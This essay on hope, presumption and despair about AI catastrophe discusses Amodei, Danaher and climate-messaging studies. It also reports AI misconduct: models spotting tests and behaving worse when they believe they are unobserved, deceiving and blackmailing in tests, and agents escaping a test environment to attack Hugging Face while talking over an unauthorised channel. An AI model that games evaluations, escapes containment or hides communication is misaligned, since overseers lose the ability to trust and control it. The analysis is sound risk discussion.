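The philosopher John Danaher defends a much more limited view in *Techno-Optimism*. He defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Peter Königs objects that this definition is too demanding, and that a techno-optimist need only think that technology makes the world better. By Königs's looser standard, a person might be a techno-optimist about antibiotics and washing machines and still expect AI to turn out badly.

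Danaher notes that optimism is compatible with fatalism. Some techno-optimists think that people are too flawed to save themselves and that technological improvement will save them, much as some religious optimists expect God to step in. This is nearly pure presumption, because on this view the good arrives whatever people do. Danaher rejects such strong versions of techno-optimism because nobody can predict technology well enough to justify them and because people can use powerful inventions for harm. His example is the nuclear bomb, which hardly anyone thinks brought an era of hope.

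He argues that a society needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones and turn them into working technology. Markets select ideas that make money, democracies select ones that most people like, and scientists select ones that survive scrutiny by other scientists. None of these specifically selects ideas that make the good prevail. An AI company could therefore succeed in the market, please most voters and publish excellent research while its systems became more dangerous, so someone has to design institutions that look for the danger.

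Danaher's modest version makes four claims:

- It is rational to believe that technology can possibly, and perhaps probably, help the good to prevail.
- Whether this happens depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together.
- Believing that they can succeed makes success more likely, because people who believe it are more likely to act.
- People should therefore cultivate the belief and act on it.

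He borrows the third claim from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who warns against believing that everything will be fine and that we can sit back. The four claims are not presumptuous, since a person who holds them all expects a good outcome only if people work for it.

The modest version may claim too little to settle much about AI. Its first claim requires only that a good outcome is possible, and even Yudkowsky thinks that people could solve alignment given enough time and attempts. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% could accept all its claims. The third claim is the least certain because Danaher's evidence comes mainly from individuals, such as patients and romantic partners with positive beliefs about the future. Confidence may lead a patient to take better care of herself, but it may lead a government either to fund more AI safety research or to decide that it has no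 need to.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems, so he could presume on his own company's powers as well as on everyone else's. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what might happen if everything goes right. He thinks AI could cure many diseases and sharply reduce poverty within five to ten years of becoming more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He argues that people need an inspiring picture of the future as well as a plan for avoiding disaster, since fear "is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough".

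In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei says that AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable, which sounds presumptuous. But he adds that the risks could derail everything, and that people's actions can greatly change how likely those risks are. He describes 20% annual growth in poor countries as a dream that won't come about by default. He is even less hopeful about politics, where he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy and peace. A reader who remembered only the cures and the growth figures might come away presumptuous, but they would be overlooking these caveats.

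Warnings take up most of Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that people can overcome the risks, and that the odds are good, if they "act decisively and carefully". He rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek to dominate people, which he thinks rests on a vague argument about incentives. He also rejects the view that nothing can go wrong because developers train AI to obey. AI companies have already seen their systems deceive, cheat and try to blackmail people in tests.

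He is unusually frank about the limits of one safeguard, testing models before release. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell during some of its tests that it was being tested. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A developer who knows and reports this is not presuming on that safeguard.

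"Our odds are good" is easy to misread, because it applies only if people act carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% if they do and 50% if they don't, and that there is a 30% chance they will. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 62%. Someone who accepted these numbers could truthfully say that the odds are good given careful action and still put the chance of catastrophe at 38%. Amodei's account suggests that careful action is far from assured. He says American policymakers have largely rejected even simple measures, such as stricter controls on chip exports, because AI is worth so much money.

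The weakest passage is at the end, where he says humanity has a way of finding the strength to prevail, "seemingly at the last minute". People survived every danger to the whole species that anyone can remember. We would have the same record whether survival had been likely or lucky, so we can't use it to judge which it was. He gives better reasons for hope elsewhere in the essay, including the thousands of researchers who work on steering AI and the first laws that require companies to disclose risks.

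### When a low estimate is reasonable

A person can think that AI catastrophe is very unlikely without presuming. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) are a good example. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They doubt that greater intelligence alone would let an AI system escape human control, and they expect people to limit AI with familiar methods, including audits, monitoring and fail-safes.

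They also ask governments to build resilience, which means making society better at noticing harm, absorbing it and recovering. Asking for this work makes their low estimate quite different from indifference. Their view could still be wrong. Slow adoption would offer less protection than they suppose if companies gave AI agents wide powers within months of inventing them, or if agents did serious damage before anyone had deployed them. Since they say what they are relying on, other people can check whether it is holding.

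Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct three arguments that critics make in the press, where the sceptical case has mostly appeared. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as misinformation and biased systems, partly by driving investment and hype. They find no evidence that it drives either. More likely, ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more worry. Even if talk of extinction did distract from present harms, the danger of extinction could be just as great.

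Another of the three arguments is that people will have several chances to intervene before AI becomes uncontrollable. It does bear on the size of the risk and may well be right, but it is easy to hold presumptuously. A chance to intervene helps only if somebody is watching, recognises the problem and has the authority to stop the work. Anyone who relies on this argument should be able to name that person.

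The economist Robin Hanson gives a different reason for doubt on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that the more people know about a connected world, the more easily they can combine its parts into frightening stories. AI could affect nearly everything, so people can tell more of these stories about it than about almost any other subject, even though it has so far done little concrete harm. This is a sensible warning against treating a long list of scenarios as proof of high risk. But Hanson begins by observing that a good outcome often needs many things to go right, while a bad one may need only one thing to go wrong. If that applies to AI, some of the fear is justified.

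### Asking AI to make AI safe

Some developers plan to have AI systems do much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a programme for aligning AI much more intelligent than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a very large scale. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

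The programme lasted less than a year. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his group had struggled to get computing power. So the plan failed before anyone could learn whether it would work, because the company did not supply what the plan needed. Work on the idea continued, and Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers in August 2026.

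Aquinas describes hope in a helper as depending on the helper's power and goodwill. An automated researcher would probably need to be very capable to solve a problem that people could not, but the more capable it is, the more harm it could do if it had aims of its own. Alignment is the problem of making sure that it doesn't have such aims. Someone who trusts a system's safety research because they trust the system, and trusts the system because of its safety research, has no independent reason to trust either.

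Supporters of the plan can answer that weaker systems, which nobody needs to fear, could help with the next ones, and those with the ones after that. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. A mathematician can verify a proof she could never have discovered, and an engineer can test a new monitoring tool on a system in which colleagues have hidden a known fault. If the tool finds the fault, its inventor's intentions don't matter much.

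But some of the work is harder to check. Suppose an AI system writes a forty-page argument that its successor will remain safe even when it is far more capable than people. Nobody can test that claim conclusively in advance, and a subtle error in the argument could be accidental or deliberate. Amodei's evidence that models can recognise tests makes this worse, because a model that behaves well on work people can check may not do so on the rest.

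Using several AI systems to check one another helps less than it seems to. If each of two checkers misses one fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they always miss the same faults, one in ten still gets through. Amodei points out that AI companies share many of their training methods, so their systems may fail in similar ways. The real figure is therefore probably between one in a hundred and one in ten, and a developer ought to measure it.

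An AI system has to earn this kind of reliance task by task. A developer might begin with problems whose answers people already know, then move to new problems whose answers people can check. It should trust the system with unverifiable work only as far as this record justifies. If the automated researchers find nothing useful, or their results don't hold up, the developer must be able to delay the next system, because a company that would go ahead regardless is no longer relying on its AI researchers for safety.

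Amodei hopes that AI will help with problems too strange to foresee, such as what radical advances in biology might do to people, but only if the AI is already trustworthy and "genuinely working on our behalf". People would therefore have to make AI trustworthy first, by themselves or at least with help they can check. Calling AI a universal problem solver without that condition would be presumption.

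### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyber tasks in an environment meant to isolate them. Hundreds of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents had also been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report, also from August.

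The attack is strong evidence against confidence in containment. The developer had built the environment to test dangerous skills, and it failed to hold the agents or to reveal promptly that they had left. The attack is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to do well on a test, and people found out and stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that other institutions noticed the harm and that society recovered, but they would also have to admit that slow adoption gave no protection here, since the agents did their damage during testing.

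The incident alone does not show that OpenAI was presumptuous, because sensible precautions can fail. Aquinas faults people for ignoring what a good outcome requires, not for being unlucky. Outsiders would want to know whether anyone had tried to break out of the environment before the agents did, and who would have received the alarm. A reader of Hanson's blog claims that the attack was predictable and that people had predicted it. If staff had heard specific warnings and set them aside, the charge of presumption would be much stronger. After such an incident, though, a developer that was just as confident in its next environment would need to explain what had changed.

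### "Others will build it anyway"

Many people who work at AI companies think the technology is dangerous and build it anyway. They usually say that if they stopped, somebody else would build it. Amodei, for example, calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company held back, others would do the work nearly as fast, and that if every company in democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries would continue.

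The belief that others will build advanced AI anyway doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to build it. If the outcome would be the same either way, a person could just as well not take part. They must also believe that it will go better if they build it, because they are more careful or responsible than their rivals. The argument therefore combines despair about cooperation with confidence in oneself. Either claim may be true, but the way they support each other is suspicious, because the less a person expects of everyone else, the more their own participation seems to matter.

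A company has trouble judging whether the confident claim is true of itself. Several companies can each believe that they are the most careful, but at most one of them is right. Quartz reads the thesis of Amodei's essay as being that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down, which would include Anthropic. Amodei partly accepts this, since he counts AI companies among the risks, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes. The desire for glory, which Aquinas blames for the presumption of novelties, could make a company overrate its own care, and a large valuation could make that mistake easier.

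The despairing claim depends on what rivals would do if they had reason to expect others to show restraint. Suppose two companies each value the four possible outcomes as follows, where higher numbers are better.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We slow down** | 4 | 1 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing is then worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so slowing is better whenever *q* is above one half. Each company may race only because it expects the other to, and a credible agreement or a shared inspector could change what both do. If racing against a slow rival were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would always be better, and only outside enforcement could stop it. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much a company would gain by winning. If the technology might kill everyone, including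 the winner's staff and shareholders, that gain may be smaller than it looks.

Amodei is pessimistic about an agreement with authoritarian governments because he thinks there is no meaningful way to enforce one. He still proposes denying those governments advanced chips for a few years, so that democracies can use the extra time to build AI more carefully under common rules. But he also says that the creation of AI was "probably inevitable" once people had invented the transistor. Even if that is true of AI in general, it doesn't follow that nobody can affect when a company builds a particular system or what safeguards it has. A year's delay could matter a lot if it let researchers finish a test that found a fatal fault.

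Anthropic acted on the race argument in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace.

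The reasoning has some merit. If a rival with weaker safeguards were a month behind, stopping alone might achieve very little, and a company that knows it wouldn't keep a promise does better to withdraw it. But the old pledge would have restrained Anthropic when restraint required a large sacrifice, and the new policy mostly drops that requirement. It also gives rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to slow down, which lowers their *q* in the table and makes racing look more sensible to them.

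The change also affects the plan to rely on AI for alignment research, because that plan needs a developer who will wait if the research fails. A company in a close race has now said that it might not wait. To trust it anyway, a person would need evidence that its safeguards will be ready in time, or that someone outside the company can make it stop. Amodei does not seem to regard cooperation as hopeless, since by September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to coordinate on its pace.

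## What studies show about hope, doom and action

If Aquinas is right that hope helps people act, people who despair of a good or take it for granted should do less to achieve it than people with well-founded hope. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly on climate change and occasionally on AI. Some survey people and look at which attitudes go together, which can't show that one causes another. Others randomly assign people to see different messages. In both kinds of study, researchers usually record what people say they would do and very rarely what they actually do.

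### Four attitudes to climate change

Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, describe kinds of hope and doubt that closely resemble the virtue and its two vices. In the first of two national surveys of American adults from 2013, they asked 674 people who accepted that global warming was happening what made them hopeful, or doubtful, that the world could reduce it. About a third skipped the question about hope. Of those who answered, 17% said they weren't hopeful, 16% mentioned what people were already doing, and 15% mentioned growing awareness. Only 9% relied on nature or God. Most doubts weren't fatalistic. A quarter of those who gave doubts said people treat the problem as a low priority and 18% blamed greed or money, while 10% mentioned nature or God and 6% said it was already too late.

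For the second survey, the researchers turned these answers into statements and asked 1,310 people how strongly they agreed with each. The statements fell into four groups. The table's comparison with Aquinas is an inference.

| Attitude | Typical statement | Nearest idea in Aquinas | Correlation with policy support and willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | Hope | 0.16 to 0.22 |
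| False hope | Nature, or science and technology, will solve the problem, so we needn't worry | Presumption | −0.30 to −0.44 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | Seeing that the good is hard to get | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late to do anything | Despair | −0.30 to −0.44 |

Correlations run from −1 to 1, so these are modest. A correlation of 0.22 means one measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other, and one of −0.44 means about 19%. But they are all in the direction Aquinas would expect, and the overall pattern was similar when the researchers controlled for gender, age, education and political views.

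False hope and fatalistic doubt were also correlated, at 0.64. People who thought that nature or technology would fix the climate also tended to think that people could do nothing about it. This fits Pieper's idea that presumption and despair both treat an open question as settled. It may also have a simpler explanation, since both sets of statements describe the outcome as beyond human control, and someone who just doubts that people can affect the climate could agree with all of them.

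Constructive hope had a stronger link with willingness to act among people who also had more constructive doubt, meaning they saw that others weren't doing enough. This fits Aquinas's account, in which people hope only for what looks difficult. But the evidence is fairly weak. The researchers describe the test as exploratory, they found no such effect on support for policies, and their statements about doubt did not form a very consistent scale.

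The wording of the questions also limits what we can learn from the survey about vice. The statements about false hope begin by saying that we don't need to worry, so we would expect people who accept them to be less willing to act. A person can agree that humans can't affect the climate without ever having wanted them to, and on Aquinas's account that person isn't in despair. The statements that measure constructive hope include flat predictions, such as that the nations of the world will cooperate, which a presumptuous person could accept.

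Marlon and colleagues measured willingness to act by asking people how likely they would be to sign a petition, write to an official and so on "if a person you like and respect asked you to". That wording makes it easy to say yes, and the study did not check whether respondents had done any of these things. The researchers also excluded 149 people with too many missing answers. These people tended to have more false hope and more fatalistic doubt, so the final sample underrepresents the people most relevant here.

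We also don't know whether the hope or the willingness to act came first. Marlon and colleagues describe interviews at the 2014 People's Climate March in New York, where some marchers said they had felt no hope until they arrived and saw how many others had come. Others still had no hope and were marching out of duty, much as van der Lugt recommends. Interviews at a march can't show how many people without hope stayed at home.

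### Good news about emissions

An experiment is a better way to find out whether hope changes what people do. *Can you picture it* (2025) explains that researchers disagree about what to expect. Some warn that frightening messages about the climate make the problem look insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless. Others think people will fall into a false sense of security unless they stay aware of the threat. The first group is worried about something like despair and the second about something like presumption.

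Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, found some support for the second worry. In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years, and the researchers wanted to know whether this news would motivate people. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and they were also less motivated to help cut emissions. The good news did not make people feel more capable of helping, although the researchers had thought it might.

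Aquinas similarly said that a sense of security leads to negligence by making things seem less difficult. The news about emissions was true, so people can become complacent without believing anything false. They may only need to hear that things are improving without hearing how much is left to do.

The optimistic message said that the problem was easing, so the result doesn't show that hope in Aquinas's sense makes people lazy. A message could instead give hope by explaining that a particular law would work and needs people's support. In *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, Feldman and Hart (2015) studied messages closer to this. In an online experiment with a national sample, they compared a message that discussed only the harm from climate change with messages about whether political action can make a difference, and examined the roles of hope, fear and anger.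 Marlon and colleagues call the results of this line of research mixed.

Researchers don't always mean the same thing by hope. If one team's hopeful message says that a species is recovering and another's says that it will recover if people protect a wetland, we shouldn't expect the two teams to get the same result. Kidd, Bekessy and Garrard (2019) complain in *Neither hope nor fear* that conservationists use "hope" and "optimism" interchangeably, and likewise "fear" and "pessimism", which makes it hard to compare their methods. They also say there is little evidence that optimistic messages lead people to do more for conservation.

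### Sharing a message and planting a tree

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested gloomy messages on a much larger scale and recorded some real behaviour. Between July 2022 and July 2023, they randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages to provoke negative emotions. Another asked people to write a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change.

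The researchers then asked people whether they believed in climate change, whether they supported policies to limit it, and whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. They also offered people a dull task, picking out certain numbers on a screen. Each completed page, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

The gloomy messages increased willingness to share the fact by 12.1% (likely range 9.8% to 14.6%), more than any other exercise did. But people who had read them planted fewer trees than the control group. The messages also reduced support for climate policies among people who had begun with low or moderate belief in climate change.

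The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. Writing a letter to a child about one's own efforts also reduced tree planting, and it is hard to see why such a letter would cause despair. It also increased support for policies more than any other exercise. The exercises that reduced planting took the longest, and the tree-planting task came last, so some people may have run out of time or patience. About half of the control group completed all eight pages of the task, which left little room for any exercise to increase planting but plenty of room to reduce it.

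When the researchers allowed for the time each exercise took, some of the reductions remained, and five exercises now seemed to increase planting. This analysis is less reliable than the main comparison because people were randomly assigned an exercise but not an amount of time to spend on it. The researchers suggest that dwelling on the damage may have made planting a few trees seem futile. That would be a small case of "nothing I do matters", but they didn't ask people whether they felt that way.

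People who were willing to share the fact also planted more trees on average, whichever exercise they had done. The gloomy messages may still have increased sharing and reduced planting, so anyone who counted only shares would have judged them a great success.

In a linked experiment, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results. The academics did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the exercises' effect on tree planting. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure how people will react to talk of catastrophe, whether about climate or AI.

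### Warnings about AI

Experiments on AI have mostly measured concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget present problems such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

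Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Both results remained significant after correction for testing many hypotheses, but a similar rise on a ten-point scale did not. Concern about present harms stayed higher than concern about extinction and didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which narrowly missed significance after correction. This effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

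People can apparently worry about extinction and bias at the same time, but this doesn't tell us whether warnings about extinction make people work harder or give up. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the article reports only how participants rated the risks. Reading five headlines once is very different from reading about doom every day for a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments also leave open whether talk of extinction affects institutions, for example by changing what regulators focus on or where research money goes.

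Researchers have also studied narrower audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk, who assessed the danger before and after the event. Because they had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group of similar people who missed the talk, it is hard to know what caused any change in their views or how long it lasted. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), AI experts read one of four randomly assigned passages. One summarized fears about alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. The study was designed to test whether experts react differently to different arguments for AI safety. A strong reaction to a passage wouldn't show that an expert later acted on the risk.

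For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which of 18 messages on six themes would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. Extinction ranked last or second to last among the six themes for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

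The researchers think that warnings like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" make people defensive because they don't want to think about their own deaths. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from research on other subjects, and the researchers didn't test it. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that work and some interest in a clear answer.

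Trippenbach and colleagues' method can only rank messages against one another, so extinction could come last and still move many people, or jobs could come first and move hardly anyone. Their focus groups suggest the second possibility is real, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The fieldwork also took place before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, and people may find the danger less abstract now.

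Surveys hint at anxiety and powerlessness. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. Respondents tended to see AI and technological change as something that happens to them. Among students, 57% felt daunted by the future. A Pew survey of American workers found that 36% felt hopeful about AI in the workplace and 33% felt overwhelmed.

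These answers are mostly about work and daily life, so they can't show that anyone despairs of surviving AI. A student may feel daunted and still study harder. Someone who distrusts AI companies may have given up hope, or may have joined a campaign to regulate them. To identify fatalism, researchers would have to ask the same people how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they think anyone can prevent it, and what they have done about it lately.

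### From climate to AI

Some of the climate findings probably carry over to AI, because in both cases nearly everyone has to rely on other people. When Marlon and colleagues asked people what gave them hope, the most common specific reasons were that others were acting or becoming aware of the problem. News that a company has let in outside inspectors, or that engineers have persuaded their managers to delay a risky system, might similarly sustain hope about AI. It would also be a better reason for hope than a general assurance that someone will find a solution.

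It is harder to give people well-founded good news about AI. Scientists can measure emissions every year and estimate how much a law has cut them, but they have no similar measure of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Ten years without one might mean that the safeguards were working or that nobody had yet built a system dangerous enough to test them. People can learn something from smaller failures, like the escape from OpenAI's test environment, and from safeguards that stop an attack. But someone who heard only about the successes could easily become complacent, as some of Hornsey and Fielding's readers did after good news about emissions.

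Ordinary people also have fewer obvious ways to act on AI than on climate change. Someone worried about the climate can eat less meat or put solar panels on the roof, as well as vote and protest. Someone worried about AI can vote, write to a representative or sign a petition, but may not know what to ask for. This could matter because, according to a psychological model that Marlon and colleagues discuss, people who feel threatened try to control the danger if they think they can do something about it. If they feel powerless, they try to control their fear instead, for instance by avoiding the subject.

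If the model is right, a frightening message about AI could push people towards avoidance more easily than one about the climate, unless it includes something they can do. The AI experiments described above don't test this inference. Even a personal task may not be enough. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared many ways of encouraging people to act, and found that telling them the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour. A message about AI might work better if it includes something people can do together.

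The audiences for climate and AI warnings also start with different beliefs. In the 63-country experiment, belief in climate change averaged nearly 86 out of 100, and gloomy messages reduced support for policies among people who started with much lower belief. Many people doubt that AI could cause extinction, so warnings might put some of them off regulation. However, the warnings made Hoes and Gilardi's participants a little more worried. It would take another experiment to find out whether such warnings also make people more willing to support a law.

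A small number of people, including senior engineers, company directors, and the officials who write and enforce the rules, have far more influence over AI than any ordinary citizen. A national survey will include few of them, if any. They have many ways to act. For example, an engineer who thinks her company's tests are inadequate can refuse to approve a release. Despair may lead her to keep signing because she assumes the release will go ahead without her. Studies that count how many trees people plant after reading bad news provide very little evidence about that.

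### Feelings and lasting traits

None of these researchers measured a virtue, which is a lasting trait that should show itself over years and in different circumstances. Most of these studies observed people on a single day, and the exercises in the climate experiment took at most about five minutes on average. *Communicating Hope about Societal Issues* (2019), a dissertation on climate change, bases its theory of hope on research into how people's judgments of a situation produce emotions. Hope in this sense is close to what Aquinas called the passion of hope, which a person may feel after reading an encouraging article and lose later that day.

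Hope must also be well founded to be a virtue, but questionnaires usually record only whether people have hope. Someone who strongly agrees that humanity will rise to the occasion because she has followed the negotiations closely gets the same score as someone who agrees just as strongly because he finds the thought comforting. The difference would show up later, if the negotiations collapsed and she changed her mind while he didn't.

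Studies of people who have worked on a discouraging problem for a long time would help. Park, Williams and Zurba (2020) point out that researchers have paid relatively little attention to whether hope encourages conservation workers to persist, although people in the field often argue about it. The same question arises for people who work on AI safety. Yudkowsky's account of burning himself out describes only one person, and people who quietly gave up years ago are unlikely to have written about it.

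A better study of AI would follow people for several years and record what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) is about persuasion, not hope, but it describes some useful measures. The researchers recorded whether British participants signed real petitions and whether they gave away some of their payment for taking part. They also offered people a tedious clicking task that earned a campaign three pence a click, up to £3. Other researchers could give people a hopeful or a gloomy message about AI, use the same measures, and repeat them a year later. They would still have to judge whether the effort was useful, since someone who had given up hope and was planning sabotage might work harder than anyone else in the study.

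## What a well-calibrated hoping person does

A person is calibrated when the things they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Nobody can measure a virtue that precisely, but hopeful and gloomy people can both check a record of their predictions to see whether they have been too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Keeping score

Suppose someone makes ten predictions, gives each a 90% chance, and sees six come true. They should have expected about nine. If the ten events are independent and 90% was the right figure for each, six or fewer would come true only about 1.3% of the time, so overconfidence is a much better explanation than bad luck. Independence matters here because if four of the predictions assumed a certain law would pass, one lost vote could make all four wrong.

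The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the result (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. This forecaster scores 0.33. Giving all ten predictions 60% would have scored 0.24 and exactly matched the share that came true, but it wouldn't have shown which six to expect. Giving those six 90% and the other four 10% would have scored 0.01. A good forecaster has to tell the cases apart as well as get the averages right.

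Nobody can score a credence in AI catastrophe this way. The event happens at most once, there is no batch of similar events to group it with, and after an extinction nobody would be left to do the scoring. Survival until 2100 would be nine times as probable on a 10% credence as on a 90% credence, so it would count heavily against the people who had said 90%. But it would be only 1.1 times as probable on a 1% credence as on a 10% credence, so it would do little to settle the dispute between those two camps. This evidence would also come too late to guide anyone's choices.

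People can at least check forecasts about AI that come due sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had the opposite trouble. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research within a couple of years. When the group later graded the scenario against events, it found that reality had moved more slowly. (A scenario is one path among many, so falling behind it is a milder error than stating a bad probability.)

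Since the errors went in both directions, neither record supports a rule of thumb such as "the experts are always too cautious" or "the alarmed are always too early". Both records also concern the speed of progress, and someone could predict benchmark scores perfectly but still be badly wrong about whether a very capable system would try to escape human control.

The speed of progress still affects the danger. The institute's median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would put the overall chance at 6%. If the benchmark results persuaded them that rapid progress was 80% likely, their estimate would rise to 8.4%. Someone who went from 6% to 50% on the same news would need a further reason, and should be able to say what it was.

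### Habits of a person who hopes well

In her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that new technologies have made the future unusually hard to foresee, so people need good dispositions more than fixed rules. One of these is courage, which she describes as a reliable disposition towards intelligent fear and hope about the dangers and opportunities that technology brings. Vallor pairs fear with hope, where Aristotle paired it with confidence. On her account, people fall short of courage if they feel either no fear of a dangerous technology or only fear.

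Vallor treats hope as part of courage, which gives some support to those who doubt that it is a separate virtue, though her definition covers reliance on other people less well. The word "intelligent" in her definition can be made more specific, and each of the five places where hope can go wrong suggests a habit.

A person who hopes well decides beforehand which evidence would change their credence, and changes it when that evidence arrives. Someone who trusted test environments to contain AI agents might have decided last January that one serious escape would raise their estimate of the danger by five percentage points. After the attack on Hugging Face, they would have had to raise their estimate or explain why this escape didn't count. Without that commitment, they could very easily have found a reason to dismiss it.

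They also hope for something specific enough to fail. No news can disprove "AI will turn out well", because it has no date and no test. In *Hoping Beyond the Human*, Bugajska (2024) distinguishes hoping for an outcome from hoping *in* something, and observes that people who hope in something sort information to fit the scenario they favour. She regards techno-utopianism as a supreme example. Sorting information this way is harder when a hope has a date, because once the date passes, people can check whether the outcome happened.

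Well-calibrated hoping people match their effort to their influence. A company director with a vote on releasing a model may have a duty to spend several days reading about the question, while a retired teacher may have a duty to spend an hour reading before an election. Either of them could worry twice as long without being able to do any more.

A person whose hope is well calibrated relies on others roughly as far as their records support, and a developer should come to rely on AI systems for safety research in the same way. It helps to keep a list of who promised what and by when, because most of us remember an announcement much better than whether anything came of it.

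A well-calibrated hoping person also keeps some fear. Bugajska quotes Seneca's remark that "fear keeps pace with hope", which he meant as a complaint, since he thought both belonged to a mind made anxious by looking ahead. But having both is useful to someone who has to act on a danger. An engineer who fears a failure rechecks her test results, and because she also hopes to prevent it, she designs the next test. In *AI #196*, the Thanksgiving issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". He is one of the more worried writers on AI risk, and he probably chose the word "yet" deliberately.

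### Learning to hope well

Weather forecasters, unlike most of us, find out the next day whether they were right. Someone who worries about AI can get similar feedback by writing down a few dated predictions each month, such as whether a company will publish a safety report by the day it promised or whether a bill will leave committee. They give each prediction a probability and check it later.

Checking one's calibration takes patience. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten predictions at 90% will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time, so ten predictions can reveal only a gross error. After fifty or a hundred, a person can start to see whether they are too pessimistic or too optimistic, and whether this happens only on certain subjects. For example, they may judge legislation sensibly but trust engineers far too much.

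Vallor draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics, and thinks people acquire good dispositions through practice, attention to good examples and regular self-examination. A prediction log helps with the last of these. It doesn't train what a person wants or give them the nerve to act on a 5% chance, so they will also need other people. A friend who errs in the opposite direction is particularly valuable, provided the friendship can withstand the disagreement.

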